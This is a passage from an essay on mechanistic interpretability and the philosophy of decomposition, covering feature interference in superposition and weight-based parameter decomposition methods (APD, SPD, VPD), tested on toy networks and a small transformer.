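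*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes how these strategies tend to develop. Scientists often begin by assigning a whole ability to one place, as Paul Broca did with articulate speech and an area of the frontal cortex. They then find that the ability involves several tasks in different places, as Carl Wernicke did for language. Finally, they discover feedback between these places, which together form what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system.

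In an integrated system, the parts interact too much to treat them as nearly independent. Bechtel argues that such a system still has parts. One model of the macaque's visual system has 32 brain regions and about 300 connections, roughly a third of those possible, yet different regions process colour, shape and motion. The parts need only "first-order independence", meaning enough independence for us to say what each one does.

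Studying such parts in isolation can be misleading. Bechtel, in *Biological Mechanisms*, gives the example of an enzyme, which may behave differently in a test tube than in a cell because its speed depends on the concentrations of other substances around it. Bechtel concludes that scientists often decompose a system conceptually, by specifying what a part does within the working system without physically removing it. Biologists evidently manage to do this, and it is close to identifying a feature without isolating it.

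*Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* argues that localization and decomposition often fail in complex organisms because of context and system-wide constraints. White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, objects that near-decomposability is the wrong requirement for biochemical pathways. In White's view, decomposition requires each part to follow the same causal laws in isolation as in the whole, and those laws are often highly sensitive to context. Weak interaction is useful for finding parts, but stable laws matter more for predicting what the parts will do together. The building example supports this distinction. Cubicles in the same room interact strongly, but each partition conducts heat in the same way whatever the temperatures, so someone who measured the partitions one at a time could still predict the whole.

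This tradition reached neural networks early. Bechtel cites a 1991 experiment by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, who gave a gating network three smaller networks to choose from and trained the system to report either a letter's identity or its location. Without being assigned tasks in advance, the system learned to use a network with hidden units for identity and one without them for location. This was an early form of the mixture-of-experts design that many language models now use. Its parts are easy to identify because they are separate networks.

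Features in superposition are harder cases, and philosophers who write about current networks, such as Williams and colleagues or Millière and Buckner, have concentrated on what the parts are and how to test them. Bechtel's discussion of steam engines suggests that someone who looks inside a network for a list of human concepts could miss the parts it actually has. An engineer asked to regulate an engine's speed by computer might list steps such as measuring the speed and calculating a correction. James Watt's governor has no parts for these steps. Its arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up and gradually close a valve. The governor's parts do have distinct jobs, but nobody would find them by looking for parts that match the engineer's steps.

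### How much random directions interfere

The comparison below extends near-decomposability to directions in an activation space, which neither Simon nor these philosophers did. It replaces heat-flow rates with the overlaps between feature directions of length 1. The overlap wᵢ·wⱼ is the interference that feature j adds to a readout along wᵢ when fⱼ = 1.

For random directions in m dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/m, so a typical overlap in 1,000 dimensions is about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Overlaps this small can still add up to large interference if there are enough of them. A layer may represent 100,000 features, and if all of them were active with value 1, the typical interference would be √(100,000/1,000) = 10, which is ten times the signal.

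Sparsity limits their number. If k other features are active with value 1, their random overlaps partly cancel and the typical interference is √(k/m). Suppose that a reading above 0.5 counts as "active" and that interference follows a bell curve:

| Other active features | Typical interference | False "active" readings among 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 20 |
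| 200 | 0.45 | 13,000 |

Going from 10 active features to 20 multiplies the number of false readings by about 700. With 20 active features, the chance of misreading any particular inactive feature is about 1 in 5,000, but nearly every input produces some false readings. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a layer that computes many outputs can have an expected share of wrong outputs below 10⁻²¹ and still make a mistake on most inputs. It recommends that anyone who claims a layer computes in superposition specify which kind of reliability they mean.

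These figures also assume that the active features are unrelated to the feature being read. Among 100,000 random directions, the 20 that overlap most with a given readout have overlaps of about 0.12 each, all with the same sign. If those 20 features are active, the interference is about 2.4 instead of 0.14. The four with the largest overlaps are enough to reach 0.5.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues place 50 directions in 25 dimensions so that every pair overlaps by 1/7 or −1/7, which lets us calculate the worst-case interference exactly. With three active features, an inactive feature has a reading of at most 3/7 and an active one has a reading of at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a cut-off between these values always works. With four, an inactive feature can have a reading of 4/7, and so can an active one (1 − 3/7), so no cut-off works for every combination. But they also show an input with six active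 features for which a cut-off of 6/7 classifies every feature correctly. Whether features are effectively independent therefore depends on which ones occur together as well as on the network's weights.

The general condition that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use is close to Simon's. A matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the sizes of all other entries in its row. The full 50-by-50 matrix fails this condition, because each diagonal entry is 1 and the sizes of the other entries in its row add up to 49/7 = 7. But every selection of up to seven features meets it, since six overlaps of 1/7 add up to less than 1. If k is the largest number for which every selection of k features meets the condition, they prove that the number of active features a ReLU readout can always identify is at least k/2, rounded down, and at most k. The features therefore need to be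 nearly decomposable only in the small groups that are active together.

The evidence about the size of interference in real language models is indirect. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Liu and others that predicts a network's loss will fall in proportion to 1/m if overlaps are about as large as those between random directions. In open language models, the loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, which is close to the prediction. But Liu and others measured the overlaps only in the layer that produces the next word, so they could not show that interference explains the loss throughout the network.

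### Where features differ from rooms

Unlike rooms, which have walls, features are directions that someone has to choose. Choosing directions with little interference is easy, because any set of perpendicular directions has none, even 1,000 picked at random that correspond to nothing the network represents. Low interference makes a proposed list of features easier to test, but it is not evidence that the list is correct.

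An overlap between two directions matters only if later layers use readouts that don't cancel it, whereas heat flows through a wall whether or not anyone measures the temperature.

The distinction between the short and the long run has no direct counterpart in a feedforward pass, because each layer acts once and there is no repeated exchange that could settle quickly within groups and slowly between them. Simon's aggregate dependence does have a rough counterpart. If feature directions are random, one can estimate the typical interference on a feature from the number and values of the other active features, without knowing which features they are. But this estimate is statistical, whereas the average temperature of room A determines its exact effect on room B's average.

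The most important difference is that temperature differences in the building always shrink, while errors in a network can accumulate from layer to layer. If each of 12 layers adds a fresh error with a typical size of 0.14 and passes on earlier errors unchanged, the typical total is 0.14 × √12, or about 0.49. If each layer also enlarges the existing error by 20%, the total reaches about 1.9. So weak interference within every layer doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps a recognisable role across the whole network, and the network also needs some way of removing the errors.

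### When interference carries the signal

Interference is not always an error, because features in real text do not occur independently. Suppose two features always have the same value f and share one dimension, with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. Then h = √2·f, and the readout w₁h returns exactly f. Half of this value comes from the feature itself and half is interference from the other feature.

Prieto and colleagues derive a general version of this. If the features vary together so closely that m dimensions capture all their variation, a linear autoencoder can arrange the directions so that the interference on feature i is exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, the amount by which the feature's own contribution falls short of fᵢ. This cooperative arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its directions add up to only m, whereas filtering out interference with a ReLU requires d directions of length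 about 1, whose squared lengths add up to about d. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the cooperative arrangement.

In their experiments, networks switched between the two arrangements as the number of dimensions changed. They trained small ReLU autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like those between months. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle and used the interference. With six to ten dimensions, the networks arranged the features in opposed pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference. With 12, every feature had its own perpendicular direction.

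The networks trained on word lists from real text used both arrangements at once. A linear decoder could recover the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two months had perpendicular directions. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an R² above 0.5 on real passages, but close to zero when each word occurred alone. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false readings in similar passages without the word.

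These autoencoders therefore use interference, which makes it a problem to identify features by intervention. A researcher who switched on the "Beatles" direction in an otherwise empty activation vector would see almost no response and might conclude that the direction was wrong. Like the enzyme in the cell, the feature works only when others are also active, so isolating it perfectly would remove most of what the network uses to detect it.

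It is still unclear whether language models use interference in this way. Prieto and colleagues reproduce two patterns that other researchers have found in language models, clusters of related features and a circle of months, but similar patterns can have another cause. When they trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, its city representations formed a map, although no pair of cities occurred together more often than any other. The network had learned each city's two coordinates. Its accuracy was 98%, and it fell to 93% when they kept only the directions in its representations that encode these coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions. The representations of nearby cities overlap because their coordinates are similar, so it would be a mistake to count these overlaps as interference between a thousand features.

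Simon's picture may fit groups of correlated features better than individual ones. If the features for months overlap strongly with each other and weakly with everything else, "this passage mentions a month" may be easy to identify even where "March" is hard to separate from "April". But seasonal words such as "Christmas" overlap with months such as "December", so the boundary between groups is a matter of degree.

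### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features in superposition is useful to a network only if later layers can compute new features from them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how one layer can compute, for every pair of on-or-off features, whether both are active, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. In Shi and colleagues' account, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it fires only if at least two of its features are active. To find out whether two particular features are both active, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

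Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with a probability of 5%. There are 499,500 pairs of features, and about 25 neurons connect to both features in any given pair. If only features 1 and 2 are active, all the neurons connected to both output 1, so their average is 1. If only features 1 and 3 are active, the average over those same neurons should be 0, but about 5% of them also connect to feature 3 and output 1, so the average is about 0.05. If feature 1 and ten others are active, but not feature 2, the average rises to about 0.5 when it should still be 0, so the method works only if few features are active at once.

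A later layer that used these readings would inherit their errors. On-or-off features allow a network to correct them, because any value other than 0 or 1 must be wrong. One can round a reading x with two ReLUs:

2·ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2·ReLU(x − 3/4)

This returns 0 for readings up to 1/4 and 1 for readings of at least 3/4. A reading of 0.9 becomes 1 and a reading of 0.05 becomes 0, so these small errors don't carry over to the next layer. A layer with fewer neurons than features can't do this separately for each feature. Hänni and colleagues instead use a random code of −1s, 0s and 1s and a similar rounding operation, and alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors. They argue that a network with layers of m neurons can then imitate a logic circuit about m^1.5 wide on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

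When an error is too large, rounding gives the wrong value, and later corrections preserve it. Rounding also can't correct errors in a graded feature, such as how positive a review is, because 0.9 may be the true value.

The number of neurons required depends on the task. Hänni and colleagues state that a layer can handle all pairs of d superposed features if its width grows roughly as d^(2/3), while Shi and colleagues report √d for a fixed number of active features. Both rates are far below the d(d − 1)/2 neurons needed if each pair had its own neuron. Such rates can be misleading at realistic sizes, though. When each input feature has its own neuron, the proven width grows only as the eighth power of log d, but that is about 25 billion neurons for a million features.

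*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing features generally takes much more width than storing them. The width needed for storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Computing them takes more because the weights must also specify which features to compute and where to put the results.

The width needed to compute outputs grows much faster with their number than the width needed to store features. Suppose a network's weights determine the order of its million outputs, and every order must be possible. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. A single layer with m inputs and m outputs has m² weights, so if each weight carries one bit, m must be at least 4,300. More layers or more precise weights reduce this by a constant factor, but the width still grows roughly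 as the square root of the number of outputs. Storing a million features needs a width proportional to log₂ 1,000,000, which is about 20.

Adler and Shavit conclude that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, and they give a construction that nearly reaches this limit. The construction recovers the on-or-off values exactly and re-encodes them at each stage, so errors don't accumulate. The limit applies to designs that must handle every task in a large family. The network for all pairs can be narrower because "all pairs" is a single fixed task that takes almost no information to specify.

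These limits are encouraging for identification. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, but if the limits are a good guide to language models, the network can compute only a tiny fraction of the features that could fit. Most directions with low interference will then not correspond to any computed feature, and the number of weights gives a rough idea of how many features there are to find.

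Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over whether training produces such networks. In 2025, Braun and others trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and others then traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the task, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

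Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed how training penalised errors. With the usual squared error, the network again learned half of the features and ignored the others. With errors raised to the fourth power, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 16 errors of 1/2, rather than four, so ignoring a feature is penalised more heavily relative to small errors. The network trained this way learned all 100 features about equally well. According to Shi and colleagues, it used five to seven of its 50 neurons for each feature, and each neuron for 10 to 12 features.

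The researchers then confirmed the shared neurons' role with an intervention. They moved the activation pattern that one feature produced on its neurons to the neurons of another feature. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second feature. No feature had a neuron to itself, and there were twice as many features as neurons, so the researchers had identified features by their causal roles without isolating them in individual neurons or geometrically. The network was small, the task was artificial, and the outputs were systematically about a fifth too small, but this is one of the clearest positive cases so far.

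### How precisely weak interference lets us identify a feature

In the earlier example, the layer has 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 features in random directions. With 20 other features active, a researcher can read one named feature's value to within about 0.14. Deciding whether it is on or off is easier. A cut-off of 0.5 gives about 20 false "active" readings per input across all the features. Only about 20 features are actually active, so about half of all "active" readings are false. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 reduces the false readings to about one in every 27 inputs and misses only 1.7% of active features. The best cut-off therefore depends on how rare the feature is.

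Interventions are similarly precise. Adding wᵢ to the activation vector raises the reading of feature i by 1 and shifts each of the other readings by about 0.03, which is rarely enough to move a reading across the cut-off. The feature is therefore causally isolated on most inputs if later layers use only on-or-off readings, but the small shifts may matter if those layers use exact values or add up thousands of readings.

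The direction is less certain. A candidate direction that has a cosine of 0.86 with the true one gives a reading of 0.86 instead of 1, and this difference of 0.14 is no larger than the typical interference. A researcher with a single input therefore can't distinguish the true direction from many others within about 30 degrees of it. That input still rules out nearly every direction in 1,000 dimensions, since a random one has a cosine of only about 0.03 with the true one. Averaging over 100 inputs in which different other features are active reduces the interference to 0.014 and the angle to about 10 degrees.

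More data helps only if the co-occurring features vary between passages. If "December" appears in nearly every passage that mentions "Christmas", the contribution from "December" doesn't average out, however many passages one collects. Only passages that contain one word without the other would help.

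## Finding mechanisms in the weights

Most of the methods described so far look for features in activations rather than in the weights, where Ramsey, Stich and Garon looked for stored beliefs. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing the weights into mechanisms, which they describe as steps in the network's algorithm.

One of their examples is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers. But if we write all the network's weights as one long vector, the fact could still be a single vector of the same length, and the weights would be the sum of this vector and others like it. Researchers call these vectors parameter components. Subtracting the component for this fact from the weights should not change the output on an input unrelated to the sky.

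### Why connections between features mislead

Someone with good lists of features for two successive layers might hope to read the mechanisms directly from the weights between them. If wᵢ is the direction of a feature in the first layer, v is the readout for a feature in the second, and M is the matrix between the layers, then the connection between the two features has strength v·(Mwᵢ), which researchers call a virtual weight.

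Overlap between feature directions distorts virtual weights. Suppose three features have unit directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and a neuron in the next layer should respond to feature 1 with strength 1, to feature 2 with strength 0.4 and not at all to feature 3. An obvious choice for the neuron's incoming weights is w₁ + 0.4w₂. Since each pair of directions has an inner product of −1/2, the virtual weights from the three features are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The connection from feature 3 is unintended but the second largest in magnitude, while the intended connection from feature 2 has nearly vanished and changed sign. A ReLU makes the unintended connection harmless when feature 3 occurs alone, because it turns −0.7 into 0, but the weights alone don't show this.

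In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) see interference from superposition as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single answers to explaining the whole model. Shi and colleagues report that for one feature in a one-layer language model, the intended connections and the interference overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues described these findings as low-confidence.

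Braun and colleagues add that sparse dictionaries limit how many entries are active at a time, but not how many connections there are between entries. A longer dictionary also has more connections to explain, even if the layer does something very simple.

### Dividing a matrix into pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present the latest version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It works as follows:

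1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ. Each piece reads its input along one direction v and writes the result along one direction u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small.
2. Train a second network to look at the activations and give each piece a score g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. The score, called causal importance, predicts how much the output depends on that piece.
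3. Multiply each piece by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with a score of 1 stays as it is. A piece with a score of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear.
4. Run the network with these altered weights. Training adjusts the pieces and the scores to keep the output close to the original, while a penalty pushes as many scores as possible towards 0.

Related pieces from different matrices can then be grouped into parameter components.

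The two-weight memory from the discussion of Inspector Clouseau shows how this procedure chooses a split. Its weights (2, 1) give 3 for the hotel question (1, 1) and 1 for the train question (1, −1). Two ways of dividing them make these contributions to the answers:

| Question | Pieces (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5) | Pieces (2, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 3 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Train | 0 and 1 | 2 and −1 |

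With the first split, answering each question requires only one piece. For example, keeping 30% of the train piece changes the weights to (1.65, 1.35), and the answer about the hotel is still 3. With the second split, answering either question requires both pieces, so the penalty is lower for the first split.

However, the decomposition depends on the range of inputs the network receives. If the network only ever received (1, 0) and (0, 1), the penalty would favour the second split of the same weights.

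### Why any combination must be removable

It would be easier to require only that the output survives when all the unimportant pieces disappear together. But this would let in decompositions that have nothing to do with the network. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, which copies its input to its output, and the only inputs are 3 and 5. One could invent a separate piece of size 1 for each input and add a third piece of size −1 to make the total right:

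1 = 1 + 1 − 1

For the input 3, the first piece alone gives the correct output. The other two cancel, so removing both changes nothing, but removing only the third doubles the output to 6. This decomposition, which is really a lookup table with an entry for each input, therefore fails the stricter requirement.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same trick for whole networks and give another reason for the requirement. If one set of pieces explains the network's behaviour on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both inputs. Explanations of single inputs can then be combined into an explanation of the model.

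### One mechanism, several features

Mechanisms and features need not correspond one-to-one. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) needs one mechanism for two features. Its two incoming weights can form a single piece that computes f₁ + f₂. Weakening or removing this piece leaves the output at 0 when only one feature is present, but the piece must stay at full strength when both are present.

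Even when a sparse dictionary finds several features in a layer, the next matrix need not have a separate mechanism for each one. Suppose a layer holds three features whose unit directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 120 degrees apart, and the next matrix multiplies everything by 1.5. That matrix equals w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ, which has one piece per feature. But when only feature 1 is active, the first piece gives w₁ and the correct result is 1.5w₁, so the other two pieces are still needed. The same matrix can be written with only two perpendicular pieces, both of which are used on nearly every input.

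Braun and colleagues suggest defining features as the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network has a mechanism that handles cats and cars together. This improves on defining a network's features by what a larger network would do, but it makes the list of features only as reliable as the list of mechanisms. A property could also be easy to read from the activations and still not count as a feature, because no mechanism responds to it.

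### From attributions to random removal

The first version of the method, from January 2025, was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It gave every component a full set of weights, used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on each input, and kept the k components with the highest estimates.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks whose mechanisms they knew. In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, each component recovered the weights for one feature. The recovered vectors pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. They also decomposed the network that applies a ReLU to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons, which later became the subject of the dispute over computation in superposition. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, although each function shared its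 neurons with others. Removing half of the other components usually had little effect on the output, but some components also contained part of a second function.

APD also had practical problems. Each component took as much memory as the entire network, gradients are often a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component, and researchers had to choose k in advance.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems. They replaced the full-sized components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, and replaced the gradients and k with learned scores and random removals. On the five-feature model, the lengths were within 1% of the true ones. They also inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the two-dimensional middle of the model. Their method correctly found two pieces there, whereas a method prone to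 splitting might have found one for each of the five features. APD failed on this network.

The new method also corrected an earlier result from APD, which had divided the matrix leading out of the 50 neurons into about 100 components, one for each function. The stochastic version instead found 50 pieces that the network uses together, in effect one large component. "Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" attributes APD's error to a badly chosen k. Because the wrong answer had looked reasonable, a similar error could go unnoticed in a language model, where nobody knows the right answer.

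These tests are also easier than they may sound. In the 100-function network, the features enter along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, so they are geometrically isolated before they reach the shared neurons. The method separated computations that share neurons, but wasn't tested on features packed into a space too small to hold them separately.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers by letting the scores depend on the other words in a text. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer that finds an earlier symbol and copies whatever followed it. They then decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing a single direction in the first MLP layer made "golf" much less likely after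 "Tiger Woods" and left the basketball sentence largely unaffected.

### From random to adversarial removal

Random removal mostly tests average cases. Suppose 100 pieces are unimportant on some input because their effects cancel, with 50 raising an output by 0.1 each and the other 50 lowering it by 0.1 each. If each piece keeps a random share of its strength, the typical error is about 0.29. But removing only the 50 pieces that lower the output causes an error of 5.

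Bushnaq and colleagues found combinations like this in decompositions trained only with random removals, and the worst ones made the output worse than random. VPD therefore adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging removals during training, and trains the pieces to withstand them.

A perfect search would be too strict, though. In networks that compute in superposition, idle circuits add small errors that mostly cancel. A search that can remove any of these circuits could always leave only the errors of one sign, which would no longer cancel. VPD makes this harder by using the same removals for every text in a batch. The search should then find faults that affect many texts and miss errors that arise by chance in only one.

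VPD also extends the definition of "simple" to include how often each piece is important. Eight circuits that write to the same neurons can add up to a single rank-one matrix, even if the network never uses two of them at once. The penalty on scores doesn't favor separating them, because one piece is in use either way. VPD therefore adds a small penalty that grows more than proportionally with how often a piece is important, so two pieces that each matter a quarter of the time get a smaller total penalty than one that matters half of the time.

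### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. They divided its 24 internal matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces in place, 2.84 with random removals, and 2.94 with only the pieces that scored above 0. The last figure is about the level the original model reached after 12% of its training, so the pieces marked unimportant evidently still contribute something.

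They compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active elements, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did, under all three ways of counting the elements. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained on each layer's output. When both were trained on the same objective, VPD's advantage disappeared, though VPD was still less sensitive to a mismatch between the training and testing objectives.

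The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. As the number of available pieces grew from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in these runs, while the number of transcoder entries in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The stable count is expected if the any-combination requirement works as intended, because a redundant piece would disturb the output whenever it wasn't needed. This removes one of the main doubts about sparse dictionaries, though it doesn't guarantee that each piece is a real mechanism.

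### Attention without single heads

VPD can also divide computations that several attention heads share. An attention head computes how much a word draws on each earlier word by comparing a "query" computed from the later word with a "key" computed from the earlier one. If the query and key matrices are sums of pieces, the attention score is a sum over pairs of pieces, one from each matrix. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, every query and key piece spanned more than one head.

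One pair of query and key pieces made words attend to the words just before them. Removing its query piece greatly reduced attention to recent words in every head that normally attended to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. Earlier researchers had attributed this behaviour to a "previous token head", but here it was spread over most of the layer.

Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It responds strongly in both "she is" and "there is", but it usually affects the output only in the second case, where an earlier "there" or "it" activates a matching key piece. Its strongest activations would suggest the label "linking verb", but its causal role is narrower, which is visible only when both pieces are examined together. The pair is also crude, since it often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

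### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that could produce this prediction on its own and found six. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and two respond to the verb. With only these six, the probability rose to 0.895.

That explanation can fail when some of the other pieces remain. When a short search chose which of the supposedly unimportant pieces to keep, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. With a set of 150 pieces selected to withstand such searches, the probability fell only to 0.443. The additional pieces presumably include many that suppress other possible words. The six pieces are therefore enough to produce the answer, but they don't fully explain how the model arrives at it. The same could be true of many circuits that researchers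 have found by keeping one set of components and removing everything else.

Longer searches break the whole decomposition. The table gives the divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the altered model, where 0 means that they are identical:

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 items in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So some ways of removing only "unimportant" pieces leave the model far worse than uniform guessing. Each search also had to use the same removals for all 128 texts in its batch, which makes it harder to attribute the failure to noise in a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that a much more robust decomposition is achievable, though they don't think one should withstand every possible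 search and haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece carries a mechanism, changing the piece should change what the mechanism does. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is active after the first character of a text emoticon, such as the colon that begins a smiley face. They kept the direction it reads from and replaced the direction it writes to with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

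Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. With ten training examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the edit in the surrounding text but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. So the edit was not the best way to change the model, and they say they picked a favourable case. The edit is still evidence that the piece does what its label suggests, because they predicted the edit's effect without having used the edit to find the piece.

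### Must some mechanisms be idle?

VPD assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least doesn't use them all equally. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that otherwise networks "couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units."

This is too strong as a claim about networks. Consider a network that copies two numbers, neither of which is ever 0, to two outputs through separate connections. It uses both connections on every input. But cutting either connection stops only that connection's output, which is a clear double dissociation, so the two connections are distinct mechanisms even though neither is ever idle.

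The premise is better understood as a limit of the method. On this network, VPD would not favor the two connections over a pair of pieces rotated by 45 degrees, because either pair is fully in use on every input. Choosing between the pairs requires other evidence, such as which output each piece affects. Saha and colleagues used this kind of evidence when they trained their blocks to support separate tasks.

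Some of the language model's mechanisms are in use almost all the time. The query and key pieces for attending to recent words were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. VPD could still separate them from the other pieces because those were important only some of the time. The researchers worked out what the query and key pieces did by removing one and observing where the model then attended.

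All versions of the method also share a more basic assumption, that mechanisms add up in the weights. According to Shi and colleagues, Olah and colleagues question it. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has yet tested whether the method separates real connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

### Isolated, or separable on each input?

One can switch off a mechanism in the weights without disturbing its neighbours in cases where one can't do the same with a feature. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees, and the next matrix reads each of them along its own direction. If features 1 and 2 are both active, each has a reading of 1/2. Removing feature 1 from the activation vector raises the reading of feature 2 to 1, because feature 1 no longer interferes with it. Removing the mechanism that reads feature 1, which is one piece of the matrix, leaves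 the reading of feature 2 at 1/2.

This works because weight space has more dimensions than activation space. Three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent, but the three pieces that read them are linearly independent because each fills a different row of the matrix. In the language model, each layer has only 9,728 pieces for about seven million weights. The pieces can therefore be geometrically isolated in weight space even when the features they read are not in activation space.

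The any-combination requirement covers only the pieces that an input doesn't need, so it doesn't guarantee that the needed pieces are causally isolated from each other. For example, if separate pieces supply f₁ and f₂ to a neuron that computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), removing either piece cancels the effect of the other.

On each input, the active pieces can therefore be separated from the idle ones, though they are not isolated from the pieces they work with. In the language model, the long searches show that even the separation from idle pieces is only approximate. Researchers can still ask which mechanisms contributed to a particular answer, but they cannot assume that a piece will have the same effect in every context.

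### A hidden code for beliefs?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument if one could erase a single item from it without affecting the others. The pieces found by VPD resemble such a code in important ways. They are parts of the weights, so they persist between inputs. Each piece is spread over many weights that it shares with other pieces, but it matters only on some inputs. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a given piece contributed to a given answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon said that this question made no clear sense for widely distributed storage.

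The toy models refute that as a general claim. The evidence from language models is weaker because the pieces only partly reproduce the model's performance, and deliberate searches can break the separation between them.

Most of the pieces also aren't beliefs in the ordinary sense. They do things like detect an unclosed bracket. The closest to a belief is the piece that links Tiger Woods to golf. But when Christensen and Smith suppressed it and asked the model to name the most famous athlete in golf, it still answered "Tiger Woods". Someone who had forgotten that Woods plays golf could not give that answer. The model seems to store the link from the athlete to the sport separately from the link in the other direction, so erasing one piece removes less than a whole belief.

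Network A would be a better test of the original argument, and it is small enough to test thoroughly. A decomposition would vindicate discrete beliefs only if it had a piece, or a fixed group of pieces, for each of the sixteen propositions. Removing the one for "Dogs have fur" should spoil that answer and leave the other fifteen correct. Removing any combination of the others should leave "Dogs have fur" correct. With 20 pieces there are only about a million combinations, so one could try every complete removal and search only over the partial ones.

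There is reason to doubt that Network A would pass. The codes for "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" have the same sum as the codes for "Dogs have scales" and "Fish have legs". Any piece of the first matrix that gives 0 for three of these propositions must therefore give 0 for the fourth. So a piece that responds to "Dogs have legs" must also respond to at least one of the others, and the hidden units would have to make that extra response harmless.

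More likely, each piece would serve several propositions, such as all those about fish. Network A would then have discrete mechanisms with separate causal roles, but no separate record of each belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon would be right about beliefs in this network but wrong to infer that nothing in it has a separate role. If instead every piece mattered for every proposition, their description of the network would be much more plausible, although dividing the weights another way might still reveal separate mechanisms.

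The comparison with Network B needs a different experiment. One would decompose only the change in Network A's weights when it learns "Fish have eggs", as Bushnaq and colleagues propose doing for fine-tuned models. If the network stores the new proposition separately, the answer about fish and eggs should depend on a part of that change that can be removed without affecting the other sixteen answers.
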